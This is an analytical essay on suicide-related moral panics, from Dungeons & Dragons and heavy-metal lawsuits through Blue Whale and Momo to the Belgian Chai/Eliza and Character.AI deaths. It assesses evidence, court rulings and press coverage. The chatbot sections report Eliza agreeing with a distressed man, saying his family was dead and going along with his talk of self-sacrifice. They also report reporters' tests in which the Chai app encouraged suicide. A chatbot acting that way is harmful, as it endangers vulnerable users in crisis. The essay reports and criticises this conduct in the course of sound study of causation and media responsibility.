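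Comparing players with other people would be a better test, but the studies were small or indirect. Carter and Lester (1998), in *Personalities of Players of Dungeons and Dragons*, found that 20 male players did not differ from undergraduates in depression or suicidal thoughts. Twenty people are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Stackpole also cites a study of more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide, which did not identify a role-playing game as a reason for any of the attempts. If these adolescents were as likely to play as other teenagers, about 50 would have been players, so this is some evidence against a strong effect. But Stackpole doesn't say what the researchers asked them.

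### The suits against Ozzy Osbourne

In October 1984 a 19-year-old Californian with a drinking problem and serious emotional problems died by suicide while listening to a record by the heavy metal singer Ozzy Osbourne. A year later his parents sued Osbourne and his record company, CBS. They argued that Osbourne had become a cult figure for troubled teenagers and sang as if speaking to each of them personally. They objected most to the song "Suicide Solution", which they said promoted suicide and urged it in a passage of rapid, half-hidden lyrics. They also alleged that one recording used sound waves to affect listeners' mental state. Bob Daisley, who wrote the lyrics, has said the song is a warning about drinking.

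The trial judge dismissed the case in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Suit's End Upheld*, CBS's lawyers had argued that Osbourne was no more responsible for his fans' reactions than Shakespeare would be for an audience's response to Hamlet's soliloquy. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 1988. At that stage the judges had to assume the parents' factual claims were true, so no court tested whether the music had contributed to the death.

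The appeal court's opinion in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (Croskey, 1988) relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, including music, with a few exceptions. One exception is incitement, which requires that the speaker intend to bring about imminent lawless action and that the words be likely to do so. The court found neither, noting that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, that none commanded anyone to act at a particular time, and that the young man was not listening to the disputed song when he died. Croskey added that no rational person would take lyrics as literal orders, but this point was weaker because the parents' case concerned listeners who might not be thinking rationally.

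The parents would have lost even without the First Amendment. To win a negligence claim, they had to show that Osbourne and CBS owed their son a duty of care, which depended partly on whether his death was foreseeable. They relied on an earlier case in which a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey killed another driver by forcing his car off course, and a court held the station liable. Croskey replied that the station had urged its listeners on in real time, whereas Osbourne had "no dynamic interaction" with his listeners. Chatbots do interact with individual users, which may weaken free-speech defences in lawsuits over chatbots.

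Another couple sued Osbourne in Georgia over their son's death. They first blamed the song's words and music, then also claimed that it contained a subliminal message, which a listener takes in without noticing. Their expert witnesses could not prove that it did, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Waller v. Osbourne*. The court ruled for Osbourne in 1991, partly for that reason and partly because the First Amendment protected the lyrics.

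### Judas Priest and the hidden words

The best-known of these cases centered on subliminal messages. In 1985 two young men in Nevada made a suicide pact. One died, and the other survived for three years. Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?* reports that the survivor at first gave the police a reason unrelated to music. Within a couple of months he was blaming the lyrics of the British band Judas Priest. The families sued the band and CBS.

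In 1988 the judge, Jerry Whitehead, said that the case could not go to trial without evidence of subliminal messages, because the First Amendment protected music and lyrics, as the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1988) reported. He ordered CBS to hand over the master tape of the album. The claim that reached trial in 1990 was that one song, "Better by You, Better than Me", contained the hidden words "do it". The main theory of causation had therefore changed from the one the survivor had given to one that the law would let a court hear.

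Whitehead ruled that free speech did not cover subliminal messages. According to *Are subliminal messages legal?*, he reasoned that people cannot debate or avoid a message they don't know they are receiving. In August 1990 he accepted that the record contained the words and that an ordinary listener would not consciously hear them, but found that the research did not show such sounds could lead to suicide. The strongest evidence at the trial showed only anxiety, distress or tension.

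That finding still looks right. An article published by the Center for Inquiry (1999) found no good evidence that subliminal messages in advertisements could influence even whether people drank Coke or Pepsi, although it also argued that subliminal persuasion might be less far-fetched than some critics supposed.

The band's singer, Rob Halford, was dissatisfied with the verdict because he thought it meant only that the families' lawyers had not proved their case. He was largely right. Unlike the California courts, Whitehead examined evidence about cause, but only for hidden sounds, so his ruling is not evidence about whether ordinary songs affect listeners who are already suicidal.

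### What the two scares left behind

The campaign against Dungeons & Dragons had little legal effect. Opponents asked the Federal Trade Commission to require labels warning that the games were hazardous and could cause suicide, according to *The Potential Benefits and Deficits of Role Playing Gaming* (2020). The commission passed the request to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which eventually rejected it. Wilson's history thesis, *Demons & Devils* (2019), dates the moral panic from 1979 to 1991. A twelve-year panic fits poorly with Goode and Ben-Yehuda's test of volatility, which requires a quick decline, although public attention may have come in bursts.

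The music industry changed more, even though it won in court. By the time of the Judas Priest verdict it had introduced a standard warning sticker, still in use today, for albums with explicit lyrics, and bills to make labels compulsory had failed in more than a dozen states that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990) reported that record companies had set up panels to review lyrics, that some large retail chains refused to stock certain albums, and that other shops checked buyers' ages. CBS had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on its defence, though its lawyer denied that the case would make the company more cautious. The pressure on the industry did not come only from the suicide suits, as campaigners also objected to sex and violence in lyrics.

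The Osbourne ruling is also still cited. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, lists it among the cases in which the First Amendment prevented liability for self-harm, along with one about an 11-year-old who partly blinded himself copying a stunt from a Mickey Mouse Club programme.

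## The Blue Whale game, 2016 to 2018

Unlike Dungeons & Dragons, a real game that campaigners blamed for deaths, Blue Whale may never have existed in the form that made it famous. From 2016, newspapers, police forces and schools in many countries warned parents about an online game in which a "curator" supposedly set a teenager 50 tasks over 50 days, the last of them suicide. Some reports linked hundreds of deaths to it. In *Blue Whale*, written for the BBC, Adeane (2019) found that neither journalists nor police had proved a link to a single suicide. But a Russian court had sent a man to prison for inciting two girls to suicide, and doctors had described young patients with injuries that seemed connected to the story.

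### Groups on VKontakte

VKontakte, or VK, is Russia's largest social network. By 2015 teenagers were using some of its groups to talk about school and crushes, and also about depression, loneliness and suicide. They swapped horror stories too, often with faked pictures or doctored video that made the stories seem real. That November a teenage girl posted a photograph of herself and died by suicide the next day. Group members talked about her feverishly, some with admiration. Daria Radchenko, a Russian researcher who studied the affair, told Adeane that nobody knew why she had died.

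Pictures of blue whales were common in these groups, for reasons that remain unclear. Some journalists pointed to whales that strand themselves on beaches, and others to a Russian rock song. Adeane suggests that whales suited the groups' mood because they seem sad and solitary.

Some of the people who ran the groups mainly wanted followers, because the owner of a large VK group can use it for advertising. The news site Lenta.ru described the administrators as nerdy teenagers who posted shocking material about suicide to collect likes and shares, according to The Moscow Times (2016). Lenta.ru also reported that this had led to some suicides, though not hundreds. However, the Investigative Committee of Russia, a state criminal investigation agency, said that between December 2013 and May 2016 the culprits had set up eight VK communities that openly promoted suicide. In both accounts, the groups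 existed before the press noticed them and posted some dangerous material.

### The figure of 130 deaths

Two more girls died in the weeks around the New Year. Their parents looked through the girls' online accounts and found that both had belonged to similar groups that contained drawings of the girl who died in November and many mentions of blue whales. In January 2016 bereaved parents founded an organisation called Saving Children from Cybercrime.

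On 16 May 2016 Novaya Gazeta, a newspaper known for investigating the Russian government, published an article by Galina Mursalieva called "Groups of Death". She counted 130 child suicides between November 2015 and April 2016, and wrote that almost all the children had belonged to the same VK communities and that unnamed adults there were systematically driving them to suicide. The article drew more than 1.5 million views. One website called it the most important newspaper text of the year (Global Voices, *Russian Media and Internet Users Debate the Ethics of Reporting*, 2016), while other readers attacked its methods and ethics within days.

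In *Social networks of death*, an academic study of the affair, Yablokov found no hard evidence in Mursalieva's article of who, if anyone, was behind the deaths. Mursalieva had printed a map covered in strange symbols and claimed to have worked out from it the cities where children would die next. One of the two experts she quoted calling for harsher criminal penalties was her son.

Evgeny Berg, a reporter at the independent Russian news site Meduza, traced the figure of 130 to one bereaved father, a founder of the parents' organisation. The father had searched news reports and other public sources for child suicides across Russia and counted those he thought were linked to the groups. His organisation had produced a brochure implying that foreign intelligence services might be responsible. Mursalieva rejected Berg's account. She told Adeane that the figure was based on the conclusions of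 more than 200 bereaved parents, that the father had only helped, and that she had checked many things herself.

Even if Mursalieva is right, the number is little evidence that a game caused the deaths. More than 200 parents could establish that their children had died and what they had found on the children's phones, but not why the children died. According to Riddle, an online publication on Russian affairs, 720 young people in Russia took their own lives in 2016, up 57% from the year before, which implies about 460 in 2015. At those rates, between 230 and 360 would have died in a typical six months, so somebody searching for cases could have found 130 even if no game existed. Patricia Pulling's list of Dungeons & Dragons deaths had the same weakness.

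Membership of the groups is weak evidence too, because teenagers who are already thinking about suicide may look for places to discuss it. The signs that parents were told to look for were so broad that many healthy teenagers would have shown them. *Death Groups*, by the folklorists Arkhipova, Volkova and colleagues, describes advice that listed saved pictures of whales, cats, butterflies and unicorns, and posts quoting poets such as Yesenin and Brodsky.

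### The conviction of Philipp Budeikin

In November 2016 Russian investigators detained Philipp Budeikin, a 21-year-old who had run one of the VK groups. Meduza's *Founder of online suicide communities on VKontakte arrested* (2016) reported that the case named 15 teenagers as victims. Ten people had testified against him, and some gave detailed, consistent accounts of how he had urged teenagers towards suicide in online conversations. The Investigative Committee of Russia's official announcement, *In St. Petersburg, charges pressed against administrator of a group of death*, referred to at least 20 teenagers.

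Budeikin kept changing his story. In May 2016 he confirmed a report that he had created his group and encouraged its members towards suicide "for fun", and estimated that about ten members had died. Within days he took this back. In November he told a news site that he had been pushing children to suicide after all, and had denied it only because he feared losing the group. Newspapers abroad repeated his contemptuous remarks about the victims. But his friends told Berg that he had posted shocking material to build an audience for his music.

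A court sentenced him in July 2017 to three years and four months for inciting two girls, aged 16 and 17. The Moscow Times' *Founder of Online ‘Blue Whale’ Suicide Group Sentenced* (2017) reported that he had pleaded guilty over 15 teenagers, but that investigators had linked him to only two. Adeane says that all but one of the 15 charges collapsed within a month of the arrest. That doesn't quite match the court reports, but in both accounts most of the case collapsed.

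Both girls survived. According to the news site Caucasian Knot (2017), the authorities persuaded one to abandon her plans, and doctors saved the other after she attempted suicide on 3 June 2016. Her attempt came 18 days after Mursalieva's article, which had mentioned Budeikin by his online name, so it is hard to know what part the publicity played.

The conviction is the strongest evidence that somebody used these groups to push teenagers towards suicide, but it is much weaker evidence of a game. Inciting two people in private conversations does not require 50 tasks, a network of curators or any deaths. The man's guilty plea is also weak evidence about the other 13 teenagers, because he had reversed himself so often.

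### Children waiting for a game

Arkhipova and colleagues spent nine months observing more than 50 of the groups. The members discussed everything from dirty jokes to trouble at school while they all waited for "the game" to start. Sometimes a curator contacted them privately and offered to play. Every curator whose identity the researchers established was a schoolchild aged 12 to 14. Some teenagers had invented what the researchers call a "catcher in the rye" game, apparently named after the novel whose hero imagines catching children before they fall off a cliff.

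Arkhipova told Adeane that the curators were copycats who had read or heard about the game and were acting it out, and that the game may not have existed in any substantial way before the article. The first claim is better supported than the second. The fieldwork probably began after May 2016, since the researchers' account runs to March 2017, and researchers who start after an article appears cannot easily tell what had happened before it.

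The copycats could still be frightening. Reporters at RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, posed as a teenage girl and within about a week had reached more than a dozen self-described players and several curators. One curator told the girl to injure herself and warned that people would come after her if she tried to leave. The curator stopped replying after the reporters sent a doctored photograph. VK blocked another curator's account before the first task was due. These exchanges show that strangers were making threats and demands, but the strangers could have been 13-year-olds as easily as adults.

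Webwise, an Irish internet-safety service, quoted a network of European helplines as saying that Blue Whale may have begun as a hoax but was becoming a real problem, because some young people and adults were using the fear of it to get others to harm themselves. Cohen argued that publicity can feed the behaviour it condemns. Blue Whale fits that idea better than the seaside riots he studied, because children took up a role that the press had described.

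### The panic in Russia and abroad

The alarm in Russia peaked in February and March 2017. Large supermarkets displayed public-service advertisements about the danger, schools held medical inspections, and a Moscow teacher told parents to read their children's messages. Parents in one WhatsApp group passed on a warning, supposedly from the police, that the Blue Whale group was planning 5,000 suicides for the coming Sunday. Another warning circulated on what looked like Interior Ministry letterhead. A journalist asked one person who had relied on it whether such a letter had ever arrived. The person replied that it had come from the internet and nobody had checked it, because the aim was to prevent harm.

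One regional governor claimed that an underground network more dangerous than Islamic State was paying for each child's death, and paying double for gifted children. State-aligned television blamed Ukrainian hackers. In March the children's rights commissioner, Anna Kuznetsova, announced the 57% rise in child suicides and gave the "death groups" as one of the main reasons. Meduza's *Russia’s Children’s Rights Commissioner has announced a sharp increase in suicides* (2017) questioned that claim the next day. The annual total for 2016 can't show whether the groups caused the rise, because it combines the months before Mursalieva's article with the months after it. The publicity is as plausible a cause as the groups, and a change in how officials counted deaths could also have contributed.

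At a rally in the city of Vologda that month, schoolchildren aged 14 to 16 said Blue Whale had been faked to discredit the internet and give parents an excuse to forbid it.

The story that spread abroad was simpler than Mursalieva's. According to Yablokov's summary, her article described the 50 days as a countdown at the final stage of a murky set of puzzles and online games. When Russian media revived the subject in February 2017, they described it as a 50-day challenge, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How A Teenager's Suicide Sparked Panic*. The fact-checking site Snopes traces the claim that the game had caused a wave of suicides to a misinterpretation of Mursalieva's article, which had counted child suicides and asserted that some of the children belonged to the same online community.

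Euronews' *Man behind blue whale suicide ‘game’ is jailed* (2017) reported that British police had posted warnings on Twitter. In Italy, a newspaper called the challenge "a bad joke" in June 2016, and the subject attracted little attention until the television programme *Le Iene* covered it on 14 May 2017 and Vice's *The Truth About ‘Blue Whale,’ an Online Game* and other outlets discussed the broadcast. *Le Iene* linked the game to an unconnected death and presented footage of adults as evidence of teenagers playing. Italian police had received 40 reports of the game by 22 May and 70 by 24 May, most of them apparently false or exaggerated.

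Families also began to reinterpret earlier deaths. One American family heard about the challenge only after their 16-year-old daughter had died, and then saw new meaning in large paintings she had made at school, which appeared to show blue whales. In India, a boy's death in the summer of 2017 started a rumour that the game had arrived. The Hindu reported that nobody had verified the game's existence, but in the same article repeated a British newspaper's figure of nearly 32 teenage deaths.

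### New laws and orders to remove links

In May 2017 Russia's parliament adopted a bill by Irina Yarovaya, the deputy speaker, that added three articles to the criminal code. The Moscow Times' *Bill Outlawing Pro-Suicide Groups in Social Networks Adopted by Russian Parliament* (2017) reported penalties of up to four years in prison for inciting or assisting suicide, and up to three for drawing minors into activities that endanger their lives. Two days after Budeikin's sentence, deputies agreed to a higher maximum of 15 years for inciting more than one person, according to RT's *Blue Whale ‘suicide game’ ringleader jailed for 3 years in Russia* (2017). Incitement to suicide was already a crime before these changes, and Budeikin was imprisoned under the old law.

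Human rights activists feared that the government would use the new articles against free speech online. Yablokov argues that this was much of the articles' appeal. In 2012, state television talk shows about youth suicide had blamed computer addiction and a lack of parental control. By 2016, when the Kremlin wanted reasons to restrict the internet, the same channels were describing a foreign conspiracy. In Yablokov's account, a newspaper that often exposed the government had given it such a reason, although Yablokov also thinks that new restrictions would have come eventually anyway. Officials also proposed other measures, including requiring a passport to go online from the age of 14.

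India's response relied less on criminal law. In 2017 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo to remove links to the game. The game had no website or app, so there was little to remove. When the Supreme Court asked the government to ban the game, the government replied that it could not because the game was not an application. Some internet providers blocked VK for a time. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, said news coverage was advertising a game for which there was little evidence.

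The Indian government then looked for the game on the devices of the people supposedly involved, which few others had done. A committee examined their internet activity, phones, call records, social media and other forensic evidence, and spoke to those who had been rescued. In January 2018 the government reported that it could not establish the game's involvement in any of the incidents. This is stronger evidence against the game's involvement than a mere lack of proof, because a game in which a stranger sends instructions every day for 50 days should leave many messages. Someone might delete them in one case, but it is hard to believe that this happened every time.

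### What was real

Mursalieva still had a fair objection to her critics when she asked Adeane who could confirm that the groups had caused a death, and how. The lack of a proven case doesn't show that the groups did no harm, particularly to members who were already suicidal.

Some of the best evidence that something happened is medical. In 2019 Lupariello and colleagues published a study of five suspected Blue Whale cases from a paediatric unit that deals with child abuse, with pictures of the patients' injuries. Roth, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating News Media Reports On the ‘Blue Whale Challenge’*, treat the study as among the first real evidence that the challenge was real. Bada and Clayton (2020), in *Online Suicide Games*, accept that the five patients had harmed themselves but say that none was taking part in a game.

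The injuries are real under both readings, which differ over whether anyone was giving instructions. The cases are evidence against the view that newspapers invented the whole affair and no children were hurt. But five patients at one specialist unit are too few to show how often this happened, and a child who has heard of Blue Whale may use its imagery to express distress that began elsewhere.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
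|---|---|
| VK groups promoted suicide | Well supported, and true before the press coverage |
| An administrator incited individual teenagers | A court convicted one man over two girls, who both survived |
| Curators used threats and demanded self-harm | Reporters received such messages, after the story was famous |
| Young people harmed themselves in connection with the story | Five clinical cases, though researchers dispute what they show |
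| Adults ran an organised game of 50 tasks | No good evidence; the curators whom researchers identified were 12 to 14 |
| The game killed 130 or more children | Nobody has proved a single death |

The first four rows describe a danger that parents would want to know about. It would have called for a warning to ask whether their child was unhappy, but most parents were told to look out for a game. Blue Whale also differs from the later chatbot cases, where the product certainly exists.

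The story later gave people a name and a set of rules to use in real crimes, and by 2023 anyone could have learned those rules from a newspaper. Tengrinews' *Founder of deadly "Blue Whale" game sentenced* reports that a Russian court gave a nine-year sentence to a man who opened a channel called "Blue Whale challenge" in 2023, invited minors to join it and urged them to injure themselves.

### How the press and social media covered it

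Roth and colleagues checked how well the coverage followed guidelines for reporting suicide. Their search of a news database for 2017 and 2018 articles about the challenge gave 2,165 results. They discarded irrelevant articles and drew a random sample of 150. Two psychology students coded each sampled article against 12 rules meant to prevent contagion and six meant to promote health. The rules came from the WHO and two American sets of advice.

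They found that 81% of the articles broke at least one contagion rule and 91% followed at least one health-promotion rule. Both totals are less informative than they look, because a single breach or a single good sentence was enough to count. More than half of the articles used the word "commit", which the researchers treat as stigmatising because people also commit crimes. That is a reasonable objection to the word, but it is a much smaller fault than describing a method. The individual results are more useful:

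| What the article did | Share of 150 articles |
|---|---|
| Treated the game as the cause of a death with little or no evidence | 81% |
| Used the word "commit" for suicide | 58% |
| Made suicide seem common or normal | 33% |
| Described the means of suicide | 32% |
| Had a sensational headline | 31% |
| Encouraged people to seek help | 37% |
| Interviewed a doctor or mental health professional | 14% |
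| Gave a direct resource such as a helpline | 2% |

The researchers were especially generous in scoring health promotion. They counted 79% of articles as treating suicide as a public health issue, but most of these simply argued that the government should ban the game. Many articles that encouraged readers to seek help suggested calling the police. Only three of the 150 gave a direct source of help.

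The figure for unsupported claims about cause is also 81%, and these claims are the more serious problem. Writers often used "allegedly" in one sentence and then described the death as though the game had certainly caused it. In one article, a family blamed Blue Whale for a boy's death because of drawings he had made. The article reported that no trace of the game had been found on his phone or laptop, yet discussed his death only in relation to the challenge. About half of the articles gave a reason why young people took part, usually without interviewing them. The most common reason was addiction to games, at 23%, while only 8% mentioned depression or earlier suicidal thoughts.

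These articles broke the rule against single-cause explanations by naming a cause that may not have existed. Many also listed the steps of the game and explained how people joined, which could have served as instructions, a problem not anticipated in the guidelines. Roth and colleagues found the same fault in research papers, one of which printed the exact steps while another included graphic pictures of self-harm.

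The sample limits how far the results apply, since 120 of the 150 articles came from Indian news sources. But Sánchez-Muros and Jiménez Rodrigo (2021) found similar faults in Spain in *Digital Media and Youth Suicide*. They analysed 161 news items published between March and July 2017 by the country's 15 most visited digital news outlets. They found widespread sensational language and detailed descriptions of methods, and little information about where to get help. They left out opinion pieces and blogs, so these faults were in ordinary news reporting. The alarm in Spain faded around the middle of 2017, when many of the reports turned out to be false.

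People on social media did no better, although many meant well. *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* (Khasawneh, 2020) covered 60 YouTube videos, 1,112 comments on them and 150 Twitter posts. People posted to raise awareness and discourage others from taking part, express sorrow, criticise participants or describe their own experiences. Most of the videos still broke at least half of nine safe-messaging guidelines, and only five asked viewers to verify their age. Other research cited by Roth and colleagues found that posts warning about the challenge tended to attract comments asking how to join.

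These studies show that the coverage had many of the features that researchers associate with contagion, but none of them counted injuries or deaths, so they cannot show that it led anyone to self-harm. The behaviour of the young curators, who were acting out a game that the press had described to them, is better evidence that the coverage had an effect. It shows that the role of curator spread, but nobody has measured how many children obeyed one.

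### Momo

The Momo scare followed a similar pattern. From July 2018, reports claimed that a character called Momo, with bulging eyes and a grotesque grin, was contacting children and telling them to perform dangerous acts, including self-harm and suicide. The reports spread to many countries, but there were few actual complaints, and many police forces could not confirm that anyone had come to harm. The warnings were most intense in Britain in February 2019, when police and schools passed them on to parents, much as Russian schools had done two years earlier. Each new warning made the threat seem better established. The case for a real danger was weaker than it had been for Blue Whale, because there was no conviction comparable to Budeikin's.

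Schools and police were in a difficult position, because a warning seems to cost little if it is wrong, while silence could cost a life if it is right. Bada and Clayton found that the cost was higher than it seemed. In their account, media reports and official warnings mainly served to spread the idea of such challenges and exaggerate the risk. A letter from a school also gives a rumour an authority that it lacks in a chat group, and parents have no easy way to find out that the school has checked nothing. The habit outlasted Momo. On 2 March 2021 the Moscow education department asked schools to tell parents that TikTok was encouraging children to take part in a mass suicide the next day, a rumour whose origins Arkhipova explained to Slovokhotova (2021), in *TikTok wants to kill our children”. Why is it fake?*

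## The first two widely reported chatbot deaths: Belgium 2023 and Florida 2024

The people in the first two widely reported chatbot cases left long conversations that others could read, unlike the supposed victims of Blue Whale in India. Those conversations can show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would have lived without it. The public first heard about both cases through relatives who blamed the chatbot.

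### The widow's account

The Belgian case became public on 28 March, in La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023). The French-language newspaper reported that a health researcher in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot made by an American start-up. It relied on a two-hour interview with his widow and her parents, and on the conversations, which the family had found on his computer and phone.

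Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics of AI at a Belgian business school, put the family in touch with La Libre and sat in on the interview. The widow's father had written to De Ketelaere about his son-in-law after hearing her on television calling for more accountability from technology companies.

The headline quoted the widow attributing her husband's death to Eliza. She was certain that he would have lived without the chatbot, and La Libre reported that a psychiatrist he had seen occasionally agreed. But the article also described two years of growing trouble. The man had become obsessed with climate change after a disappointment in his research, put his doctorate aside, withdrawn from his family and turned intensely religious. About a year before his death, and before he found the chatbot, his wife had pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist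 on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

According to La Libre, the chatbot almost always agreed with him. It said it was attached to him, told him that his wife and children were dead, and continued the conversation when he began to talk about sacrificing himself so that AI could save the planet.

Other journalists had known about the death for weeks. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023), Tim Verheyden of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT explained why VRT had not interviewed the widow. VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether the man had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have had a psychosis or was taking medication that affects behaviour. The intermediary called such questions intrusive and sensational, and said the aim was to discuss how to prevent further cases. Verheyden concluded that a direct link was hard to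 prove and that the published extract showed, at most, that the chatbot had not stopped the man.

Verheyden was right to ask his questions, because a psychosis could explain both the strange conversations and the death. But he seems to understate what La Libre found. Even if the man was psychotic, the chatbot did more than fail to stop him, because it agreed with him and told him his family was dead.

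### What reporters found in the app

Reporters could try Chai, the app the man had used, though they could not repeat his conversations. For De Standaard's *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), a journalist created a new chatbot on the app and pretended to be depressed. The chatbot offered some support at first, then encouraged suicide. The app showed no warning and did not suggest a helpline.

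De Standaard sent a screenshot to Thomas Rianlan, a co-founder of Chai Research. He replied that the bots were meant as friends and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent a picture of a new notice directing users to an aid organisation. His co-founder William Beauchamp told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that they had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death. Motherboard then tested the app and found that it still gave dangerous information to a user who explicitly asked for help to die.

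These tests are good evidence that the product was unsafe but weaker evidence about the Belgian man's death, because the reporters chose what to type and De Standaard was talking to a chatbot it had made rather than to Eliza. It matters less that Motherboard's prompts were explicit, since a suicidal person might well ask the same thing. Beauchamp said the app had 5 million users, so even a rare failure could have affected many people.

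### Errors in the retelling

La Libre had described Eliza as using ChatGPT technology. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* repeated the mistake, and the newspaper corrected the text the next day. Eliza ran on GPT-J, a free alternative from a group called EleutherAI, and Chai had trained the model further. The same confusion appears in a monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor covers events in which an AI system is alleged or shown to have caused or contributed to harm. Its entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), names GPT-J in its summary but a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in its explanation, which also states that the death "directly resulted" from the system's use. An AI wrote at least the summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not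 represent its official views. The entry does not mention that the main evidence for the cause was the family's opinion.

The Deep Dive's *Popular AI Chatbot Convinces Man to Commit Suicide Over Climate Change Worries* made a worse error. Motherboard had published dangerous replies that its own reporters obtained from the app, and The Deep Dive presented such replies as advice that Eliza had given the dead man. It also turned Chai's admission about its design into a denial. It reported that Beauchamp did not think AI should take the blame, because Eliza had a crisis feature, but Chai had added that feature after the death. Motherboard had reported that Rianlan said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had made the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging".

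The first coverage also suggested that an unseen person was to blame. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), an interview for La Libre, De Ketelaere said that somebody was evidently using the chatbot to have fun with the man, and she placed its developers in "the dark web". Yet she also said she had learned that developers could not type replies live and could only supply sample dialogue in advance. The person she described resembles the adult curators of Blue Whale, for whom there was no good evidence either. Rianlan's explanation, that the model was trained to be emotional and engaging, is less dramatic but if anything more worrying, because such training affects every user.

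### Belgian officials and the complaints against Chai

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, had spoken to the family the week before the story appeared. On the day of publication he called the death a serious precedent and said it was essential to establish who was responsible. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) reported that he had also set up a working group to propose changes to the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting.

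On 15 April 2023, De Ketelaere and Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, asked the Belgian data protection authority to act in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*. A second document, *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), went to the consumer authorities in June. Dewitte had told the newspaper Le Soir that emotional dependence on Eliza had led the man to suicide, but the complaints did not depend on proving this. Dewitte explains in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that their main argument was that Chai had no process for finding and reducing risks to its users. They also objected to weak age checks and unclear handling of personal data. They chose Chai over its competitors because it rewarded outside developers for keeping users engaged rather than for keeping them safe.

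De Ketelaere had found the family a newspaper, interpreted the conversations for its readers and, within three weeks, filed a complaint against the company. She was a moral entrepreneur in Becker's sense, and the first coverage relied heavily on her as an expert while she was also campaigning. That does not make her wrong, and the argument in the complaints is more careful than her remarks about the dark web.

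Later reports were mostly about the app, Chai. The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) revealed that Belgian authorities had opened an investigation into Chai in July 2024 after Dewitte's complaint, though the article wrongly described the dead man as Dutch. In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator reported that Chai had not directed users to support services after detecting self-harm in their messages, although Chai's founders had said three years earlier that they were fixing almost the same problem.

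### Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His death became widely known that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. News organisations reported the death and the lawsuit together, so most readers learned of the death from one side of a court case. Character.AI announced suicide-prevention features on the day Garcia filed the lawsuit, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

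A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it, the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they say happened and why the law should provide a remedy, and they choose which messages to quote. At that point nobody has cross-examined a witness, and the defendant has not had to hand over its records. The allegations may all be true, but no judge or jury has weighed them against the other side's evidence.

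The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's account. Her son began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that became romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024, and he died five days later, soon after he found it and messaged one of the characters.

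This sequence fits Garcia's explanation that the app caused the boy's decline, but he may instead have withdrawn into the app because he was becoming ill. His illness and his use of the app could also have made each other worse. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was to blame. Garcia's lawyers could use this to argue that the real danger had gone unnoticed, but it also shows how readily people blame a teenager's troubles on whichever technology they know about.

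The coverage was inconsistent about the cause. The Washington Post wrote that the boy had died "after talking with" a chatbot, which gives only the order of events, but its headline, that some AI friendships "are ending in suicide", implied a causal link.

Like Patricia Pulling, Garcia lost a son, blamed a product he used and became a campaigner. She told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). She also had a written record of what the product had produced, which Pulling lacked.

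### The free-speech defence

Character.AI and the other defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a motion, as in the Californian suit against Ozzy Osbourne, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a plausible legal claim. In May 2025, Conway let most of Garcia's suit continue on that basis, without examining what had caused the death. Her order mistakenly dates the boy's death to February 2025, four months after his mother sued.

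The company's main defence was the First Amendment. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes its argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech said to have caused a minor's suicide. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. The precedents in Conway's order include a 1989 decision that the First Amendment protects Dungeons & Dragons.

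Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had listed similar media without explaining how a language model's output resembled them. Video games won protection because they communicate ideas through elements such as plot, dialogue and music, and she wanted a similar argument for the chatbot's output.

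| Issue | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Product liability | Could continue, for defects in the app but not for ideas or expressions within it |
| Negligence and wrongful death | Could continue |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough |
| Google's liability | Could continue, on the theory that Google supplied part of the product and knowingly assisted the company |
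| Claims against Alphabet | Dismissed; Garcia had already said she wanted to drop them |
| The founders' objection that a Florida court had no power over them | Denied for the time being; they could raise it again after 90 days |

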